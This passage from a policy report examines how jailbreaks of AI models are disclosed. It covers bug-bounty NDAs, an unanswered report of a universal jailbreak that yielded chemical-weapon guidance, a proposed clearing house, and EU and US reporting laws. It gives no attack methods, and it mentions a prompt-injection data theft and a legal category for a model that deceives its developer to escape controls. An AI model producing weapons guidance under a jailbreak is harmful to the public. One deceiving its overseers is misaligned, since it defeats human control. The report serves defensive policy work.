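OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty from a temporary contest into a continuing programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, but it still requires an NDA. In the previous contest, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*).

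After the dispute with the government, Anthropic opened a different kind of programme, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is unpaid but open to anyone, with no NDA, according to an essay by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, which is also the table's source for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

| Developer and programme | Who may enter | Harms covered | Pay | NDA | Right to publish | Right to tell other developers |
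|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only that the programme exists and that they take part | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, biological | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that pass OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000, less for partial success | Yes | None stated | None stated |
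| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | No | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |
| Google | Anyone, through feedback buttons | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme | None | None known | No terms known | No terms known |
| Meta | No jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks excluded | None | None known | No terms known | No terms known |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | Jailbreaks excluded from its bounty | None | None known | No terms known | No terms known |

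OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty is not in the table because it excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's public bounty for flaws in its code also excludes jailbreaks but lists an email address for reporting them.

Researchers who sign an NDA may still not be paid. Anthropic grades submissions to its biological programme with an internal rubric, at its sole discretion. A researcher could spend weeks on a jailbreak, receive nothing because Anthropic thought the answers it produced were too vague, and still have no right to publish it. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish everything the researcher submits.

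Anthropic's terms also conflict on flaws that affect several companies. In its general disclosure policy, Anthropic asks finders to report a shared vulnerability to each affected organisation and promises never to restrict such reports, but its biological programme forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous. A careful finder would ask for written permission before telling another affected company, such as OpenAI, whose model would stay exposed in the meantime.

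### An unanswered report to xAI

Without a programme, a researcher's report may go unanswered. Rich Barton-Cooper says he found a universal jailbreak for a model from xAI, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025. The company's bounty rules sent people with "model issues" to a safety email address, so he wrote there and attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

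This is one case, told by someone campaigning for better reporting channels, and xAI's side is missing. Somebody at the company may have read the email and fixed the model without replying. But Barton-Cooper had no way to find out, and a company that wants such reports can easily acknowledge them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary vulnerabilities within three business days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could be used against them in court.

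When a vendor ignores a report, a software researcher can set a date and publish the flaw. That threat has kept vendors responsive since the 1990s, but it works only if the researcher is willing to carry it out. No responsible researcher would publish a working jailbreak that produces chemical-weapon instructions, even if the developer had ignored the report. Researchers therefore have the least power to make developers act on the most dangerous jailbreaks.

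### Why developers want secrecy

The best argument for NDAs is that if a finder posts a jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, anyone can use it to collect weapons information, and a later repair cannot take that information back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. A prompt can also remain dangerous after the repair, because it may work on other models or need only a small change to work again.

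Anthropic's agreement also covers its test questions and the details of its classifiers. Both would help attackers, because the questions show which biological knowledge the company most wants to protect, and the classifier details could show how to avoid detection.

These reasons justify keeping a jailbreak's method secret, perhaps permanently, but they are much weaker reasons to hide that the jailbreak existed. Anthropic's agreement covers "even resolved" jailbreaks, so a participant may not say, for example, that the company repaired a serious flaw in March, even if saying so would help no attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements do more for developers' reputations than for public safety. Governments and customers cannot learn from participants how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take.

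NDAs may also drive away the people developers need. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, asks why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the technology forum Hacker News were mostly critical. One was very interested in the subject but thought signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments don't measure how many skilled people stay away. Those who do can post their jailbreaks on social media instead. Anthropic has warned that someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid channel for reporting it.

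Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's cyber programme to outside pressure after the Fable 5 shutdown, not to a difference in how severe the risks are. The timing supports them, but there is also a technical difference: defenders can patch the software that a cyber jailbreak helps to attack much faster than anyone can protect people against a new pathogen. That could explain why Anthropic is stricter about biological prompts and answers, but not why the biological agreement has no end date.

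Even a programme without an NDA can delay a researcher's disclosure indefinitely. In its public bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' "right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities" but asks them to say nothing until they have its written confirmation. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, and researchers who publish without it may lose the safe harbour.

### The proposed middle course

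Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set disclosure period had passed. They could also notify governments, and other developers whose models had the same flaw.

Suppose a biologist in developer A's programme finds a universal jailbreak that also works on developer B's model. Under an agreement like Anthropic's current one, she tells A and then needs A's consent to tell B. A might warn B itself, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have an information-sharing agreement. But she could not make A do so or check whether it had.

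Under the narrower agreement, she could send the prompt to B and to a government tester in the same week. Later she could write that both models had a universal biological jailbreak, and say when she reported it and how long each company took to fix it. Buyers could use this to compare the two companies, and attackers would learn little from it.

The set period is the most important part of the proposal, because work on a jailbreak may never end. The period also has to suit both companies. If A finished in ten days and she published then, she would reveal a weakness that B had not yet fixed.

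An agreement would also need to define "general terms". Naming the model, the type of harm and the dates is usually safe, but naming the family of techniques could let a skilled attacker work out the rest. A could ask to read her account beforehand and remove technical details, but it should not be able to remove the fact that the jailbreak existed, because that would reimpose the old restriction.

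Developers may object most to the clause on governments. Fable 5 came off the market after Amazon discussed it with officials, and any company might fear that a bounty participant could cause the same outcome. One answer is to name a technical body, such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute, that could repeat the attack before other officials acted on it. Officials could still shut a model down, but they would start with a tested result.

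The clause on other developers raises the risk of a leak, because those developers need the actual prompt to repair their models. The finder would have to send it through a secure channel to a named person bound by the same embargo. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually give this job to an independent clearing house, which would check finders' identities, notify all affected developers at once and pay the bounty from a fund the developers share. They would also let finders appeal to an outside expert if a developer graded a jailbreak too low.

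Barton-Cooper has in effect already tried part of the middle course. Ten months after he wrote to xAI, he published the date, the company and the type of weapon, but withheld the prompt. He could do this because he had signed no NDA or other agreement. If he had reported the same flaw through a programme with terms like Anthropic's, he would have needed the developer's permission to mention it.

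## Who can write the standard and make developers follow it?

As far as Barton-Cooper could tell, xAI never acted on his report of a universal jailbreak, and he could not point to any rule that required an answer. Developers could agree on such a rule among themselves or leave it to an independent clearing house, or a standards body or legislature could write one.

| Route | Who decides | Whom it binds | What the public sees | Consequence of a breach |
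|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement through the Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Members, but they choose what to share | General progress reports | No published penalty |
| Independent clearing house (proposed) | Its own staff, with a rubric that developers help to write | Developers that join | Severity, frequency and repair times for each model | Bad publicity |
| Formal standard | Committees at bodies such as ISO and ETSI | Nobody, until a contract or law refers to it | The text of the standard | Depends on the contract or law |
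| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Every company within its scope | Varies, since many reports stay confidential | Fines and other enforcement |

Suppose a researcher privately tells developer A about Lullaby, the fictional jailbreak that works on four developers' models. Nobody has used it to do harm. Under nearly all the rules now in force, A could fix its own model without telling the other three developers.

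### An agreement among competitors

The Frontier Model Forum's six members (its four founders, Amazon and Meta) signed an agreement on sharing safety information in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the agreement, which covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. If A shared Lullaby, B could test its own models with it or train a filter on it, but could not use it to advertise that A's safeguards were weak.

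However, A would not have to share it, because the agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that the information they shared had helped them make their models safer. The update doesn't give the number of jailbreaks, affected models or repairs, so outsiders can't tell how often one member warns another.

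Rivals cooperate when they all stand to lose money. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to share signs that Chinese competitors are training imitation models on their models' answers. US officials estimate that such copying costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. The benefit to A of warning others about Lullaby is less obvious, because A would have to admit a weakness to help its competitors. It might still warn them in the hope that they would return the favor, or because a disaster at one company could bring regulation on all of them.

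The agreement also leaves out some of the developers that most need warnings. Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, and its developer is not a member of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

Members also still use their own definitions of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the level of hacking ability at which each company would add safeguards. Amazon's threshold is a model that helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. One of Meta's is a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network by itself. A model could reach one threshold without reaching the other. The Forum found much common ground but acknowledged that each developer has to judge for itself what words like "significant" mean. Its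 draft rating scale for cyber jailbreaks may narrow the differences.

Competition law limits how far competitors can cooperate. Agreeing on a filter's technical design is probably harmless, but agreeing on which customers to refuse might not be. In testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June, the Forum's director called for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Eight days later, the government used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market.

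A larger group has proposed a more open system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). More than 120 organisations in an alliance led by NVIDIA published plans for it in August 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports. Members would confidentially report incidents and near misses, affected organisations would get timely warnings, and no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE is still a draft, and it mainly covers AI agents that do things they shouldn't, so it is uncertain whether it would accept reports of a chatbot jailbreak like Lullaby.

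### A clearing house with its own staff

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give the job to an independent clearing house instead of the developers. The researcher would send Lullaby to the clearing house, which would check her identity and have her sign a narrow confidentiality agreement. Its staff would grade the jailbreak with one rubric for all developers, and outside specialists would check whether the answers were dangerous. The clearing house would then tell all four developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time and start a limited embargo.

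The clearing house could also hold a shared set of attacks for training classifiers. If D had only two people working on safeguards, they could start from the same examples as A's much larger team. Once the embargo ended, the clearing house would help the researcher publish and pay her from a fund the developers share. It would also add the case to public statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

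Gleave's experience at FAR.AI explains the emphasis on independence. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. A neutral grade would help with the disputes over severity, but it would do little about the timetables unless the clearing house could also put pressure on slow developers.

CERT/CC, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave take as their model, has that power because of its 45-day deadline. A clearing house could not publish a working weapons jailbreak, but on day 45 it could announce that D's model still had a critical jailbreak, without describing the method. For this to work, D would have to give up any veto over the announcement in advance, and the clearing house would need the right to publish it even if D left the scheme.

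If four companies pay for the clearing house's bounties and one threatens to leave over a bad grade, the staff have a reason to be lenient. Fixing fees for several years would help, and so would public money. The clearing house would also hold a collection of unfixed jailbreaks, a danger that FLARE-AI avoids by not storing reports.

No developer wants to be the only one with published failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore ask each developer to announce that it will join a shared severity framework if its competitors do. A developer risks little by making this promise alone, and if enough developers make it, they can all join on the same day.

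### What a formal standard could add

Developers could apply ISO's two existing standards to jailbreaks, but these don't require a disclosure timeline or include a method for testing a flaw that appears in one out of 20 attempts.

Standards bodies have started to write about AI specifically. In April 2025, the European standards organisation ETSI published TS 104 223, a specification on securing AI that requires developers and operators to have a public vulnerability disclosure policy. A developer could apparently comply with a policy that excludes jailbreaks, as Google's does. ISO and IEC's project on security threats to AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, offers guidance, not requirements. In the United States, Meserole points to recent and forthcoming NIST guidance on the security of AI agents. None of these provides a common procedure for Lullaby.

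Developers have more reason to follow a standard when buyers or lawmakers refer to it. A hospital could refuse to buy a model from a developer that doesn't follow the standard. EU law offers a stronger incentive, because a company that follows a recognised standard may find it easier to prove that it complies with the law. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, makers of some important products can assess their own compliance if they apply a harmonised standard to the product's main function (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

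Formal committees also include buyers, governments and researchers, so their standards have more legitimacy than a text written by the six largest sellers. An international standard usually takes years, though, and GLM-5.3 changed the baseline for hacking ability within four months of the Fable 5 dispute. A committee could sensibly standardise the format of a report or the way to count attempts, but a list of comparison models would be out of date before the committee voted on it.

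### Twenty-four hours under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Most of its other requirements, including a coordinated disclosure policy, take effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers report through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

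Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective measure is available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the full notification.

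Suppose Harrow sells Tidebook in the EU, and confirms at 9 am on a Monday that a fraudster has used a prompt injection to copy visitors' telephone numbers. Harrow must send the warning by 9 am on Tuesday and the notification by 9 am on Thursday. If it blocks the attack the following Monday, the final report is due 14 days later. Under the legal text, any "corrective or mitigating measure" starts the 14 days, so Harrow could add a new filter without claiming to have removed the weakness from the model.

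It must also tell the affected users. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team may tell them itself.

Manufacturers don't have to report Lullaby while it is harmless. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that even a previously unknown vulnerability needs no report unless there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it without the system owner's permission. It is unclear whether a jailbreak that criminals had used would qualify, since they may have had permission to use the chatbot, though not for that purpose. The Act's definition of a severe incident concerns the protection of data and functions, or malicious code in the product or a user's systems, so it fits a leak like EchoLeak's much better than a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon.

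The Act also leaves out many hosted models. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's July guidance, an app installed on a phone is a covered product, but a service used only through a web browser is not, unless it supports a covered product. A manufacturer's remote processing counts as part of the product if the product needs it to perform a function. A chatbot's phone app needs the model on the developer's servers to work, so the model would probably be covered through the app but not through the website. The Commission has said it may issue further guidance on the overlap with the AI Act.

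Anyone, including an outside researcher, may voluntarily report a vulnerability or near miss. Under the law, notifying the authorities does not by itself increase the reporter's liability. But Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the platform will not accept voluntary reports until a later phase.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports. Fines for breaking the reporting duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act's article on fines applies only from December 2027.

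### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act applies directly to hosted models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The accompanying Code of Practice is voluntary and describes one way to comply. Regulators presume that a company following the Code meets the Act's requirements, while other companies must prove compliance by other means.

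Serious incidents include deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and major security breaches, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The Code requires a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the two-day deadline applies even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause.

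Lullaby is not an incident on this list, so A would not have to report it as one. The regulator could still learn about it indirectly. Developers that follow the Code send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before release, and have to keep assessing those risks afterwards. If Lullaby showed that A's main safeguard didn't work, A might have to revise its assessment. Even then, A would be reporting on its own model and would have no clear duty to warn B.

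At least one company outside the Forum, xAI, signed the Code's safety chapter in 2025. Meta, a Forum member, declined to sign the Code but still has to obey the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Separate duties apply to high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. According to Freshfields' summary of the Commission's draft guidance, providers of these systems have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days in urgent cases.

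### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

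Three of the law's four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. With Lullaby, the deception comes from a user, not the model, so A would not have to report it. But the fourth category shows that a legislature can require a report before anyone is hurt.

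New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor and legislature agreed to bring the bill closer to California's law, so it probably doesn't cover a harmless jailbreak either.

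| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | Must a developer report a harmless jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Active exploitation or a severe security incident | 24 hours | No |
| AI Act, using the Code | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days | No |
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours | Probably not |

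### Washington's voluntary rules

There appears to be no general federal duty to report jailbreaks. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that, since the export controls on Fable 5, a licensing system has existed in practice.

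The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework. A column in Semafor compares this with approving medicines by secret methods, which would inspire little confidence. The columnist defends the government by arguing that the science is too young for there to be much to publish, and that what officials learn about hacking abilities could be strategically valuable. That is a good reason to keep test questions secret but a poor one to withhold the risk level at which officials would ask for a delay, since a developer can't prepare for a limit it hasn't seen. Testing before release also doesn't address jailbreaks that people find later.

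On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. SpaceX's participation matters because the Forum's agreement doesn't cover Grok. The January standards could require reporting of particular flaws, which the announced deadlines don't, and an auditor could check whether a company answers the reports it gets.

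The closest thing to such a duty in the United States is Anthropic's promise, made after the Fable 5 dispute, to tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks. The promise binds only Anthropic, which decides which jailbreaks are significant.

### Why a developer may prefer not to know

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If A acknowledges the report of Lullaby and an attacker uses Lullaby four months later, a victim's lawyer can show that A knew about it. The lawyer may struggle to prove that anyone read the email if A never replied. A company could therefore be safer in court if it leaves reports unread than if it reads them and is slow to fix the problem.

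Silence no longer protects a company once a clearing house or regulator can prove with a dated copy when it told the company about a flaw. The company's best defence is then to repair the model promptly. Legislators can also make reporting less risky. Besides the protection in the Cyber Resilience Act, the Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither provision excuses a company that reports a flaw and then doesn't fix it.

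Broad immunity would be a worse solution, because a developer that can't be sued has less reason to fix vulnerabilities. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. Anthropic opposed it, and OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism.

Concern for reputation can also encourage or discourage good practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Poor grades may embarrass a company into improving. But suppose developer A pays for reports, receives 40 in a year and repairs most within a week, while developer D has no reporting channel and receives two. A table of known jailbreaks would make D look 20 times safer. Public statistics would have to include repair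 times and whether each developer accepts reports, or D would benefit from having no reporting channel.

### Small developers and the weakest model

A large developer can keep someone on duty to meet a 24-hour deadline, but a six-person company may have to stop work on the repair to fill in the form. ENISA's platform does not connect automatically to a company's own systems, and a manufacturer that chooses the wrong national team may have to file again. EU law reduces the burden by providing a helpdesk and exempting micro and small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

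The AI Act's strictest duties are meant for very few companies. The Code's drafters assumed they would apply to about five to 15 providers, according to a drafters' statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The drafters warned that the Act's threshold, a fixed amount of computing power for training, could soon cover hundreds of models. The Code also lets small firms comply in simpler ways.

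Exempting small companies from paperwork is reasonable, but if they were also exempt from repairing dangerous jailbreaks, attackers could use their models instead. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest advanced models an attacker can reach.

By their estimates, an attacker who would settle for any of the four models they tested would pay $58 to break Grok 4.5, the cheapest. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break, that attacker would still pay $58. If Grok's developer made it as hard to break as Gemini, the price would rise almost fivefold.

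This applies only when the models are equally useful to the attacker. An attacker who needs hacking skills that only Fable 5 has can't switch to Grok, so strong safeguards on the most capable model are worth having even when others are weak. It would therefore make more sense to base a developer's duties on what its model can do than on the company's size or the product's price. The US testing framework may not do this. According to a Politico report cited by Semafor, it would cover only top-tier American models and exempt cheaper ones.

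Honest customers can also switch to a competitor's model, as a programmer might after tiring of Fable 5's new classifier. If only one developer adds a strict filter, that developer loses customers while everyone shares the benefit.

### The best case for voluntary rules

Companies share more when sharing carries little legal risk. If anything A told the Frontier Model Forum could later trigger a legal duty or a lawsuit, A's lawyers would let it say very little, and B might never hear about Lullaby. The Forum therefore wants formal incident reports to cover only clearly defined, serious events, with voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings.

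Broad reporting duties can also make the important reports hard to find. Every advanced model has jailbreaks, and a law that required developers to report all of them would mostly produce descriptions of trivial ones. Companies would interpret vague terms differently, which would make their reports hard to compare. A short deadline could force a developer to send conclusions before it had found the cause. The people reading the reports would also need the skill and authority to act on them, which a reporting law doesn't provide.

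Voluntary rules are also easier to correct. The Forum can change a definition in its rating scale after the comment period, whereas a legislature might take years to amend a bad one. The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows the risk of legal power without an agreed scale.

These are good reasons to define duties narrowly and protect the companies that report. But they depend on developers using the voluntary channel, and the Forum has published too little to show how often its members use it.

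### The best case for binding rules

Voluntary rules work best on companies that would have behaved well anyway. Grok's developer is outside the Forum, and any member can leave. The developers with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to join, because they have the most to lose from publishing their results, yet attackers will go to them first. A law covers these developers without their consent, and the EU's law also covers foreign companies that offer their models there.

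A common duty would also require all four developers to block Lullaby within the same period, so none would lose customers to a competitor that hadn't blocked it. The researcher wouldn't have to depend on A's goodwill to get B warned, and developers would face consequences for a false statement to a regulator that they don't face for a vague progress report.

Present laws mostly don't require developers to report a jailbreak until it has caused harm or is being actively exploited. This rule works tolerably for software bugs, because the public learns of most serious flaws through an advisory anyway. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons may never have an advisory, and people may have died by the time it meets the legal definition of an incident. The objection about trivial reports doesn't apply to these jailbreaks, which are rare enough for a regulator to read every report.

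Law has limits too. It can't recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, and a badly chosen threshold could stay in force for years. The AI Act deals with the second problem by putting the duty in the statute and much of the detail in a Code that the Commission can revise more easily. Developers that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, are still bound by the duty. But no legislature has yet required the first developer that learns of a jailbreak to warn the others.
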